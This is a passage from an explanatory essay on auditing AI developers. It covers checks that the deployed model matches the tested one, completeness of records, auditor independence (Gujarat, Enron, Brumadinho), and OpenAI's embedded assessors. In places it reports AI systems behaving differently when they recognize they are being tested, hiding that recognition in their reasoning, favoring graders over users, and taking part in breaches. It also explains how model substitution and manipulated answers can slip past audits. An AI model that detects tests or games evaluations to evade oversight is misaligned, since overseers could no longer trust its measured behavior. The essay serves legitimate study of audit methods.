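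A more ordinary but fair objection is that audits take up staff time. The Frontier Model Forum says that rerunning a developer's tests comprehensively takes substantial time and computing power, and METR thanked employees at all four companies for their effort on its pilot. This would be harder for smaller developers. Deeper access can reduce the burden, because an auditor who can search the records doesn't need an employee to collect them, and one who has the developer's code doesn't need weeks to rebuild a test. Collecting records for an auditor can also help the developer. Anthropic's staff came across the January break-in by Opus 4.6 while doing so.

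## How auditors check that the evidence is genuine

For years, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States that met emissions standards only in the laboratory. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* explains that software in the cars detected emissions tests and turned the full emissions controls on only during them. In normal driving, the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the standard. The software recognized a test from the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running, according to the violation notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*.

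Researchers found the problem by measuring exhaust on real roads with portable equipment. In September 2015, EPA told all manufacturers that it was adding evaluations to look for such software, according to The Auto Channel's *EPA Update on Recent Volkswagen Announcement* (2015).

A clean laboratory result shows that cars on the road are clean only if the laboratory tested the car that customers buy, kept the bad readings as well as the good ones, and tested a car that behaves the same way outside. Volkswagen's cars failed only on the last point. An AI auditor has to establish the same three things:

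- The system tested is the one in use.
- The records are complete.
- The system behaves under test as it does in use.

Any of these can fail without fraud. Northmere retrained its model after the test because nobody thought to stop the retraining, and an engineer can forget to log an incident. An AI model can also learn to recognize tests without anyone intending it to, whereas Volkswagen's cars did so only because the company installed software for it.

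### Is the tested model the one in use?

The easiest check is a *cryptographic fingerprint*, a short string computed from the model's weights that changes if even one weight changes. If Northmere had recorded fingerprints on March 3 and March 20, anyone comparing them would have seen that it tested one model and released another. But a fingerprint only identifies a file, so it can't show that Northmere's servers use that file to answer customers. A company can save money by sending some requests to a cheaper model.

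To check whether the public chatbot uses the model that was tested, an auditor can compare answers from both. One answer proves little because a language model chooses its words partly at random, but differences between models show up over many answers.

Suppose the auditor sends the chatbot 200 ordinary requests and uses the tested model to calculate how surprising each answer is. About 1 percent of the tested model's own answers would count as very surprising, compared with 20 percent of a cheaper substitute's. If the tested model wrote all 200 answers, the auditor should expect two very surprising ones, and there is only a 1.6 percent chance of six or more. If the substitute wrote a tenth of the answers, she should expect

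(20 × 0.20) + (180 × 0.01) = 5.8

and would see six or more about 52 percent of the time. If she treats six as grounds for suspicion, she will rarely accuse an honest company, but she will miss this substitution almost half the time. With 400 requests and a limit of nine, the false-alarm rate stays near 2 percent and she catches the substitution about 82 percent of the time.

Some tests fail to detect small substitutions. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that a test comparing two sets of answers did no better than chance when the substitute model supplied 20 percent of them. A provider might also recognize an auditor's requests and treat them differently, so *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) uses requests that look like ordinary traffic.

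Honest companies also make checking harder when they change settings such as the *temperature*, which controls how random a model's wording is. *API-TAIL* (2026) first finds the temperature that best fits the whole batch of answers, then counts the answers that still look surprising. The auditor sets the limit on surprising answers by running the claimed model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations. On 26 services that appeared honest, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9 percent. An audit of 200 requests cost less than 16 cents and also needed two to eight minutes on one AI chip.

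The table gives the percentage of simulated audits that detected a substitute for Qwen3.8-27B, a model with public weights. Each audit used 200 requests like those of a typical user.

| Substitute | Answers 5% of requests | Answers 10% | Answers 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, another developer's model | 94 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller sibling | 69 | 99 | 100 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from an outside provider | 19 | 69 | 98 |
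| Qwen3.6-27B from its developer's own platform | 0 | 0 | 7 |

The test is good at detecting unrelated models, but it almost never detected the previous release when that model ran on its developer's platform. This is a serious weakness for auditors of AI developers, because the most likely mix-up is between two versions of the same model, as happened at Northmere.

The auditor also needs the weights of the claimed model, or a trustworthy way to run the calculation on the developer's computers. It is practical to repeat the test every week, but a weekly test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate would have a 93 percent chance of wrongly flagging an honest company at least once a year. Auditors should therefore run a larger test before treating a flag as a finding.

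### Proofs and attestation

A cryptographic proof can show that a particular set of model weights produced a given answer. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced a prototype called FlashProve on November 2. The company first publishes a *commitment*, a fingerprint that ties it to one set of weights. It can then attach a proof to each answer showing that those weights produced it. The auditor can check the proof on an ordinary processor without seeing the weights or learning anything about them from the proof.

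Such proofs used to take far too much computation to be practical. In February, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) still described the best ones as thousands of times slower than running the model. Anthropic's FlashProve takes about 72 to 94 times as much chip time as running the model, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. Anthropic tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters and public weights. Using one chip, it proved a batch of 24 requests in under four minutes, or about nine seconds per request, and checking each proof took about 17 seconds. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, reported that the only earlier proof for the same model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 *tokens* (words or pieces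 of words).

Proving every answer would still be impractical for a popular chatbot, but an auditor needs only a sample. If Northmere proved one in 1,000 answers, its computing costs for answering customers would rise by only 7 to 9 percent. FlashProve can make its proofs after customers have received the answers, so the auditor could wait until then to choose a sample at random. If another model had written 5 percent of the answers, a sample of 59 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one that Northmere couldn't prove.

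Auditors can't yet rely on FlashProve to check that evidence is genuine. Each request can contain at most 1,024 tokens (Razzaq, 2026, *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*), but an AI agent working on a long task may process far more. Pogorelec reports that Anthropic doesn't promise that its paper, formally verified protocol and working code match, so someone has to check by hand. A proof also covers only the model, so Northmere could relax its filters without affecting the proof.

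Another system, Attestable, handles longer texts, but less is publicly known about it. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, its launch results include a text of about 16,000 tokens, proved at 53 tokens per second. The launch post calls these "alpha results" and doesn't name the type of proof or give the total proving time. An auditor would need those details before relying on the system.

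The main advantage of these proofs is that they keep the weights secret, so an auditor with white-box access may not need them. *TOPLOC*, published in 2025, describes a method in which the provider records compact fingerprints of the model's internal activity as it answers. An auditor with the same model can recompute that activity and check it against the fingerprints. The method made no errors in its developers' tests, even across different types of chip.

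In *hardware attestation*, a protected part of the hardware takes a fingerprint of the software when the computer starts and signs it with a key that the manufacturer installed. The auditor checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the approved version. This takes much less computation than a proof, because the chip computes each answer only once. It is also more mature. The noze article reports that Google had it in production by November 2025, and that Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs described their own scheme in June 2025. But the auditor has to trust the chip's manufacturer and the physical security of the machines. Auditors also can't yet rely on secure enclaves, which use similar hardware, for the largest models.

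### Are the records complete?

Even if the auditor has confirmed which model Northmere sells, the company may have others she doesn't know about. Northmere's computing records left 0.7 million chip-hours unexplained in one month. The auditor can check whether those chips were in use against evidence that Northmere didn't produce, such as its electricity bill. If a busy chip and its cooling draw about one kilowatt, 0.7 million hours of work would use about 700 megawatt-hours, roughly a tenth of the site's monthly consumption. Idle chips would use much less, so if the bill is correspondingly lower than full use would imply, the chips were probably idle and the gap is a bookkeeping error.

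*Compute accounting* of this kind can't detect small amounts of work. Suppose all the measurements together are accurate to within 2 percent. For Northmere's 10,000 chips, the margin of error is 144,000 chip-hours a month. At 400 trillion operations per second per chip, that is enough for about 2 × 10²³ operations. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token of text, so Northmere could train a model with 20 billion parameters on 1.7 trillion tokens within the margin of error. Such a model would be well behind the frontier. But compute accounting would also have missed Northmere's two extra weeks of training if they used 100 chips, because that is only 33,600 chip-hours.

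The accounts also show how long the chips were busy, but that doesn't establish what they were doing. According to Razzaq, one possible use of FlashProve is to confirm that hardware is really serving customers. Proofs for a random sample of answers would support the customer traffic entry in Northmere's accounts, but they couldn't show that the chips did nothing else.

For other records, the auditor chooses her own sample, as she did with the trial conversations. But a sample from the incident log can only reveal problems with logged incidents. To find unlogged incidents, she has to start with events that should have left a record, such as customer complaints and service outages, and look each one up in the log. If the log leaves out 10 percent of incidents, checking 29 randomly chosen events gives her a 95 percent chance of finding at least one that is missing. Financial auditors check sales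 records similarly, starting with shipping documents and looking for the matching sale.

Employees can tell auditors about events that were never recorded. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that giving an auditor a million documents is the same as giving them nothing. "These auditors need access to people, primarily," Chiodo said. He probably understates the value of documents, since people forget things and may have reasons to stay quiet. But Northmere's auditor did learn of the unlogged filter failures from two engineers.

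The auditor can also compare Northmere's public statements with its internal records. Brundage and colleagues point out that public information rarely reveals whether a company softened or withheld negative findings. For each factual claim in the public risk report, the auditor looks for the source in internal documents, including earlier drafts. Northmere states in its public report that "outside experts found no way past the filters." In an early draft, two of three experts found no way past them, but the third succeeded on the second day. The change may have an innocent explanation, for example that Northmere fixed the weakness and the third expert then failed. The auditor should ask who removed the third expert's result and look for evidence of the repair. METR compared Anthropic's public and private estimates in this way in its November review.

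### When the company refuses

A company may refuse to give the auditor a record. When a party withholds evidence, a court may draw an *adverse inference*, concluding that the evidence would probably have hurt that party's case. An auditor can reason similarly, but a refusal is weaker evidence if companies with nothing to hide would often refuse too.

Suppose the auditor thinks there is a 20 percent chance that Northmere's monitoring logs contain a serious problem. She expects a company with such a problem to refuse access 60 percent of the time, and a company without one to refuse 15 percent of the time because of cost or security. After a refusal, the probability of a problem is

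(0.2 × 0.6) ÷ (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.15) = 0.5

If both kinds of company refused equally often, a refusal would leave the probability at 20 percent. The auditor can learn more by offering to read the logs in a locked room at Northmere and leave with only notes. If a company without a problem would refuse this offer only 5 percent of the time, and a company with one would refuse it 50 percent of the time, a refusal raises the probability from the original 20 percent to 71 percent.

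The figures are guesses, and even 71 percent doesn't establish a defect. The auditor should report what she asked for, what she offered and the reason Northmere gave, and withdraw any conclusion that depended on the logs. Otherwise a company could get a better report by refusing access than by showing the auditor a problem.

### Does the model behave the same outside the test?

In August 2026 the nonprofit lab Transluce reported that frontier models behave differently depending on whom they think they are talking to. Its researchers kept the tasks the same and changed only the user's identity. The effects were small on average, but with AI lab employees, the models tended to answer more cautiously and to reason at greater length and more critically. An auditor who sends requests from a recognizable account may therefore see a more careful model than customers do.

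A test can be unrepresentative if the model recognizes the user or recognizes that it is being tested. METR warned in March that Opus 4.6 might recognize tests. Older models sometimes revealed in their reasoning that they had recognized the user, but in newer ones this is "no longer visible," according to Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce. Auditors can still search a model's chain of thought for remarks about being tested, but finding none is now weak evidence that the model hasn't noticed the test.

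Auditors can make tests harder for the model to recognize by using ordinary customer accounts and building the tests from real conversations. They can also measure how much recognizing a test changes the model's behavior by comparing its responses to two versions of the same task, one obviously artificial and one realistic.

Northmere's auditor writes 300 harmful requests in the style of a standard test, and the chatbot complies with 6 of them, or 2 percent. She then places the same requests in the middle of realistic conversations, and it complies with 27, or 9 percent. The difference is 7 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 3 to 11. She should report the 9 percent, because the 2 percent mostly describes how the chatbot behaves when it recognizes a test. Even 9 percent could be too low, since the chatbot may have recognized some of the realistic requests as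 tests. If it had recognized every request in both versions, the two rates might have matched, and she might have wrongly concluded that recognition made no difference.

An auditor with white-box access can look for activity inside the chatbot that distinguishes obvious tests from real use, dampen it and repeat the test. If the chatbot then complies with harmful requests more often, it had probably been refusing some of them because it recognized the test. But the change may also damage other abilities, such as recognizing a harmful request, so the auditor needs to make comparable changes to unrelated activity and check that they don't have the same effect.

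Chiodo wants auditors to sample a model's behavior when it doesn't detect that it is being observed, but Steinhardt told Krywko that randomly sampling interactions "doesn't let you anticipate new problems before they happen." Sampling real use is the closest AI equivalent to measuring a car's exhaust on the road, and it gives the best evidence of common behavior. But if a model does something dangerous in one conversation in a million, an auditor would need to examine about three million to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. Auditors therefore still need tests that try to provoke rare and serious behavior, even though the model may recognize that it is being tested. Steinhardt said the field doesn't really know how to solve this problem.

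### What a formal guarantee requires

In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) try to prove how much a black-box auditor can detect when a company deliberately changes its answers for the audit. They study systems that make yes-or-no decisions, such as approving loans. The auditor measures unfairness as the difference between two groups' approval rates. The theory assumes the worst case, in which the company receives all the questions at once, knows they came from the auditor, and changes as few answers as possible to make the approval rates equal.

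To catch this, the auditor uses a private set of cases whose correct answers she knows. Suppose a bank's system approves 60 of 100 applicants in one group and 40 of 100 in the other. To look fair, the bank has to change 20 of the 200 answers, or 10 percent. The auditor expects an honest system to get no more than 15 percent of the cases wrong. If the system originally got 8 percent wrong and every change adds an error, its error rate rises to 18 percent and the auditor catches the bank. But if it originally got only 4 percent wrong, its error rate rises to 14 percent and the bank passes.

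The general result depends on three quantities: the number of cases *n*, the tolerance for errors *τ*, and *δ*, which measures how far the correct answers themselves are from equal approval rates. If the auditor treats every system within the tolerance as equally likely, she can calculate in advance her chance of catching the company. When *δ* is zero, she has no chance, because making the approval rates equal doesn't move the company's answers away from the correct ones. When *δ* equals *τ*, she is certain to succeed. Between these values, her chance rises with the number of cases. If *δ* is a tenth of *τ*, the geometry behind the result gives her about a 20 percent chance with 100 cases and 98 percent with 1,000.

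These figures are optimistic. When there are many cases, almost all the systems within the tolerance are close to its limit, so treating them as equally likely means assuming that the company's system is nearly as inaccurate as the auditor will accept. A company with a more accurate system can change some answers and stay within the tolerance, as in the bank's second example. In experiments with US census data and photographs of celebrities, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues found that a company could hide differences of 10 to 20 percentage points. As they raised the number of cases to 5,000, the unfairness a company could hide fell to zero in only one of the four settings they plotted.

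The guarantee fails if the company knows what the auditor will accept as honest answers, because it can then choose answers that look both fair and honest. An auditor who relies on a public dataset therefore has no protection. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) tries to reduce the need for private knowledge by using cryptography to hide the auditor's questions from the company. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) concludes that a company with a sufficiently flexible model can always manipulate a black-box audit without losing much accuracy, and that regulators should therefore get deeper access. Chatbots are even harder to audit because many of the requests they receive have no single correct answer to compare with.

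## What independence requires

An auditor is *independent* if it has no ties that would make it less likely to look for defects or report them. An auditor can have good evidence of a defect and still leave it out of the report. Readers can rarely tell whether this has happened, so they have to judge the auditor by its ties.

### What a clean report tells a reader

Suppose a hospital thinks there is a 20 percent chance that Northmere's safety protocol has a serious defect. The auditor finds such a defect 60 percent of the time and never raises a false alarm. Among 1,000 companies like Northmere, 200 would have a serious defect, and the auditor would find 120 of them.

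If the auditor discloses 90 percent of what it finds, it reports 108 of those defects. The other 92 defective companies get clean reports, and so do the 800 sound ones. The chance that a company with a clean report has a serious defect is therefore

92 ÷ (92 + 800) = 0.103

If the auditor discloses only 30 percent of what it finds, it reports 36 defects, and 164 defective companies get clean reports:

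164 ÷ (164 + 800) = 0.170

A clean report from the more candid auditor cuts the hospital's estimate from 20 percent to about 10. The same report from the less candid one cuts it only to about 17. This is an application of Bayes' rule. If *p* is the reader's initial estimate, *f* the chance of finding a defect and *d* the chance of disclosing it, the estimate after a clean report is

*p*(1 − *fd*) ÷ (1 − *pfd*)

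Even an auditor that finds 90 percent of serious defects leaves the hospital at 15 percent if it discloses only 30 percent of them.

An honest auditor's report is also less convincing if readers can't tell that the auditor is honest. If the hospital thinks the 90 percent and 30 percent auditors are equally likely to have written the report, its estimate falls only to about 14 percent. So auditors need to be independent in ways outsiders can check.

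### Where the pressure comes from

Money is the most obvious source of pressure on an auditor. If a small audit firm earns a third of its revenue from Northmere, a harsh report could cause several employees to lose their jobs. Northmere could pay the whole fee before the work starts, so that the payment can't depend on the conclusion, but the auditor would still be thinking about next year's contract.

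A company that secretly chooses which audit to publish can mislead readers even when every auditor is honest. Suppose Northmere privately hires three auditors who work separately, and publishes only the most favorable report. Each auditor finds a serious defect 60 percent of the time and discloses 90 percent of what it finds, so each has a 54 percent chance of reporting a defect that exists. The chance that all three report it is 0.54³, or about 16 percent, which leaves Northmere an 84 percent chance of getting at least one clean report. A hospital that knew about this arrangement would lower its estimate of the chance of a serious defect only to about 17 percent. Choosing secretly among three honest auditors misleads readers about as much as hiring one auditor that hides 70 percent of its findings. METR's pilot with four developers had a milder form of this problem, because a company could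 withdraw early without readers knowing.

Advising a company creates a different conflict of interest. If a consulting firm writes Northmere's 200 biology questions and audits Northmere the following year, it has to decide whether to report that its own questions measure the wrong thing.

People also move between auditing firms and AI companies. An auditor who hopes to work at Northmere has a reason to be agreeable, and one who used to work there may be examining a friend's decisions. Former employees of an AI company may still own its shares.

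An evaluator that refuses all payment can still worry about losing access, because it can study unreleased models only if their developers let it. One commenter on *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* objected to judging evaluators by their associations, but thought their fear of losing access to models if they speak out was a much better criticism. The investigators of the Hugging Face breach gave some direct evidence of this pressure when they disclosed that worry about putting off other companies had affected some of their drafting.

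A shared outlook mostly affects what an auditor looks for. If Northmere's safety team and its auditor learned from the same papers, and both believe a scheming model would reveal itself in its chain of thought, neither may look for one that doesn't. The auditor could then mislead readers even if it disclosed everything it found. The same commenter pointed out that expertise is rare, and that it is better to criticize specific decisions than to infer misconduct from personal ties. That is fair, since a rule against such ties would exclude many people able to do the work. But readers can want a second reviewer with a different background without suspecting the first of misconduct.

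### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how these pressures affect auditors comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the experiment, which changed the rules for half the industrial plants in the study and kept the existing rules for the rest.

Since 1996 the state had required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit from a firm that they hired and paid. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off dishonest firms, and no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row. But the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant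 cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers put 233 plants under new rules at random and left 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
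- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to remeasure a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also remeasured pollution at some plants still under the old rules. Auditors had reported that 7 percent of these plants exceeded the legal limit for soot and dust from boilers, but the colleges found that 59 percent did. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention.

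The table covers all the pollutants in that comparison.

| Share of readings within the limit | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| According to the colleges | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| According to the auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Difference, or false compliance | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

The new rules cut false compliance by about 80 percent. If auditors never exaggerated pollution, these figures imply that they reported 35 percent of the readings above the limit under the old rules and 86 percent under the new ones. Those rates are close to those of the two auditors in the hospital's example. A reading that an auditor reported as clean had about a one in three chance of being over the limit under the old rules, and about a one in twelve chance under the new ones.

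Some firms audited plants in both groups at once and reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules. These firms knew how to report accurately and did so when it was profitable, so the improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors with better ones.

The plants also reduced their pollution. About six months after the last audits, it was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average at plants under the new rules. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues explain this by the regulator's penalties, which gave the dirtiest plants the most reason to respond to accurate reports. The regulator rarely imposed severe penalties for small violations, but it often warned of closure or cut off the electricity at plants more than ten times over the limit.

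The size of the reduction is less certain than the change in reporting. It depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules, and capping the most extreme readings lowers it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate benefits of $7,300 per plant against costs of $1,300, but warn that these figures depend on strong assumptions.

The experiment tested all four changes together, so it can't show how much random assignment or central payment would achieve alone. Two results suggest that the accuracy bonus and the checks each had some effect. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus began. Auditors whose work the colleges had recently checked also became more accurate at plants under the old rules, perhaps because they realized that checks could happen there too. Checking one reading in five can be a strong deterrent, because an auditor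 who falsifies ten readings has an 89 percent chance of having at least one remeasured, if each check is an independent draw.

The study lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues note that auditors and checkers might eventually have started to collude. AI evaluators also differ from firms that sell cheap audit reports to textile plants. But the experiment is strong evidence against relying on certification, rotation and the threat of expulsion, because Gujarat already had all three when its auditors were inventing readings.

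### Enron and Brumadinho

In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other work, mostly consulting. Enron had paid Andersen for advice on some of the partnerships that Enron used to hide its losses and debts. When Enron collapsed in 2001, Andersen was responsible for judging arrangements it had advised on.

Even when a bad audit could badly hurt an audit firm, the people doing the audit can have more to lose by doing it well. Enron's fees were only about half a percent of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so by DeAngelo's reasoning, Andersen had so many other clients to lose that it should have been hard to corrupt. But Enron was the most important client of the partner in charge and one of the largest at the Houston office. When an accounting specialist at Andersen objected to some of Enron's methods, Enron complained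 and Andersen took him off the Enron account.

Safety certification has failed in similar ways. In 2018 the German testing company TÜV SÜD certified the stability of a dam that held waste from a mine owned by Vale near Brumadinho, in Brazil. The dam, which also belonged to Vale, collapsed in January 2019 and killed 270 people. Brazilian prosecutors alleged that Vale had replaced another engineering firm that would not certify the dam, and that TÜV SÜD's engineers knew the dam fell short of the usual safety margin. In an email before the certification, one of the engineers worried that Vale would pressure them to sign. TÜV SÜD also did consulting work for Vale. It has denied legal responsibility for the collapse.

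If the prosecutors are right, Vale benefited from selecting among auditors, as a company does when it hires three and publishes only one report. The public saw the certificate but not the earlier refusal. A rule could have required Vale to disclose every auditor it had engaged and dismissed, along with each auditor's own account of why it left. This would have been a small burden, and people living below the dam might have learned of the danger.

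### Remedies and their costs

After Enron, Congress barred US auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. A rule like this removes the consulting income and keeps auditors from judging their own advice. In AI, it would rule out many qualified auditors, because few people can test a frontier model and many of them learned how by helping a developer. A narrower ban could stop auditors only from examining work they had helped with. The firm that wrote Northmere's biology questions could then audit Northmere's computing records, but another auditor would have to examine the biology test. The firm would still depend on Northmere for income, so the narrower ban would work best with a limit on the total the firm could earn from Northmere.

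*Rotation* forces a company to change auditors after a fixed period. An auditor that has to leave gains less by pleasing the client. Three former chairs of the US Securities and Exchange Commission testified in favor of it, as Duflo and colleagues note, but Congress did not adopt mandatory rotation of audit firms. Each new auditor starts with less knowledge of the client, and METR's reviews of Anthropic have benefited from knowledge of earlier ones. Gujarat's three-year limit shows that rotation does little if companies choose the replacement, because auditors can then attract new clients by being known as lenient. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where learning a client's business is expensive. This probably applies to AI developers, whose systems take months to understand.

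Brundage and colleagues recommend *cooling-off periods*, during which people who leave an AI company can't audit it and people who leave an auditor can't join a company they examined. AI changes so quickly that a former employee's technical knowledge may be out of date after a year. Some researchers will also refuse to become auditors if it closes off better-paid jobs. These drawbacks are easier to justify for people who lead audits than for junior staff. A waiting period achieves little if a former employee keeps shares in the company, so auditors should have to sell or disclose them.

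Brundage and colleagues also want urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on auditees. Several other parties could pay:

- *A central pool.* Developers pay a levy, and a separate body assigns the auditors. This is the closest to what worked in Gujarat. Someone has to make developers contribute, and the body that assigns auditors becomes worth lobbying. A pool would also achieve little if developers could still choose whom it paid.
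- *An insurer.* An insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk, so it wants an accurate report. But it has no financial reason to care about harms that its policy excludes, or about the part of a catastrophe that exceeds what it could ever pay. It may also prefer to keep the report private.
- *The state.* A government can compel access and doesn't need the developer's business. It may struggle to match the salaries that AI companies pay, though, and may want a favorable report on a model that its own agencies use or that it considers important for national security.

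A pool seems the best option for routine audits because its main difficulties are administrative. An insurer's interest in the truth is weakest for the most extreme risks, which are the frontier AI risks that worry many people most.

### Who inspects the auditors?

None of these arrangements ensures that an auditor does careful work. In US finance, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects audit firms and can fine them or bar them from auditing public companies. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. It would be a nonprofit that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and its standards would need government approval.

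Even established audit firms often fall short. In 2023, the board found that in 46 percent of the audits it inspected, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The rate fell to 39 percent in 2024, when it was 20 percent at the four largest firms. Inspectors choose many of the audits because they look risky, so the rates for all audits are probably lower. The rates also don't measure how much inspection improves auditing. The Gujarat study had a comparison group of plants under the old rules, but nobody knows how well US auditors would work today without the board.

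An inspector also needs funding. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers pay for independent studies of audit quality. If the companies' contributions were voluntary, the inspector would face the same pressure as the auditors it inspects. The US board avoids much of this problem because the law requires public companies and brokers to pay its fees.

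Establishing what the auditor should have found is harder in AI. A college in Gujarat could visit the same chimney ten days later and measure the same pollutant, but no comparable instrument measures the risk that a model is scheming. An inspector could still check the parts of an audit that have definite answers. At Northmere, the inspector could draw a fresh sample of trial conversations, rerun the biology test on the released model, and look in the auditor's notes for findings that never reached the report. To measure skill, the inspector could give the auditor a model with a known hidden flaw, as researchers do in auditing games. This would measure only the chance that the auditor discovers a flaw, because an auditor in a game has no client to please.

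### The ties of AI evaluators

METR relies on donations and doesn't charge AI companies for its evaluations, but it accepts free model access and computing credits from them. Companies could therefore still put pressure on METR by withholding access or credits. In the Hugging Face investigation, for example, the investigators would have had trouble reading so many transcripts without OpenAI's credits.

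In November 2026 OpenAI began bringing in *embedded assessors*, people from outside organizations who work inside the company. It chose four organizations. OpenAI's announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, lists disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods among the rules for assessors. The assessors' ties to the company differ a lot. The table draws on the announcement, the assessors' websites and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

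| Assessor | What it examines | Possible threat to independence |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether OpenAI would notice | Earlier joint research with OpenAI on the same subject |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers; OpenAI reportedly considered buying it |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward), and its monitoring | Needs OpenAI's permission for further access |
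| Transluce | OpenAI's own tests of its models' alignment | Offers a tool for analyzing AI agents, which developers could buy |

Goodfire is the clearest case of a supplier rather than a third party, because OpenAI's researchers are the main audience for its findings and will use them to improve safety. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also relays a report that Goodfire turned down an offer to be bought for more than $5 billion, which suggests that it values its freedom but doesn't change its role in this project. Goodfire's work may be very useful to OpenAI, but it shouldn't count as an independent audit.

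Apollo's case is harder to judge. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes earlier work with OpenAI in which Apollo tested training methods meant to prevent scheming. Testing a method is different from designing it, and some of the joint work produced unflattering results, including the finding that models can increasingly favor what a grader wants over what users ask for. But Apollo would have to criticize its own work if it found that those tests had missed something. It can lessen this problem by having people who did not work on the earlier research check that part of the assessment.

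Both pilots are also short. Apollo is sending six people for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week exercise. A short pilot limits how close the assessors get to the people they examine, but it also makes them think about whether OpenAI will invite them back. A contract for several assessments, which OpenAI could end early only for stated reasons, would reduce that pressure.

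In September, Sam Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access". NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the new program falls far short of that promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo can speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, it must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more employees.

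This rule makes it harder for an employee to raise a concern without the company knowing. It would matter less at a company where employees were confident that talking to an assessor was safe.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff a few weeks earlier. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face breach, and that Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a program manager.

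On September 9, a letter to OpenAI from Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) cited new reporting and research suggesting that the company may have limited the independent audit of the breach, and that the agents' operation was broader than OpenAI had acknowledged.

OpenAI said the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it didn't give specific reasons or link the dismissals to METR or the breach.

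The researchers gave a different account in a letter published on October 8 and in their own posts. Korbak said OpenAI had told him, though not in writing, that he lost his job because of how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the company accused her of accessing an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and that she had asked IT to remove it when she no longer needed it. Balesni believed the three had lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. In the letter, the researchers said Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them, and they denied leaking to the press concerns about monitoring OpenAI's Astra model.

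These accounts could both be partly true. If Korbak gave METR something that OpenAI's rules did not allow, the company could call this mishandling sensitive information and he could call it doing his job. To decide who was right, an outsider would need to know what Korbak shared, what the rules said at the time, and whether OpenAI had tolerated the same conduct from others, and none of this is public. Wang and Korbak also reported different reasons for their dismissals, which makes it hard to treat the two as a single case.

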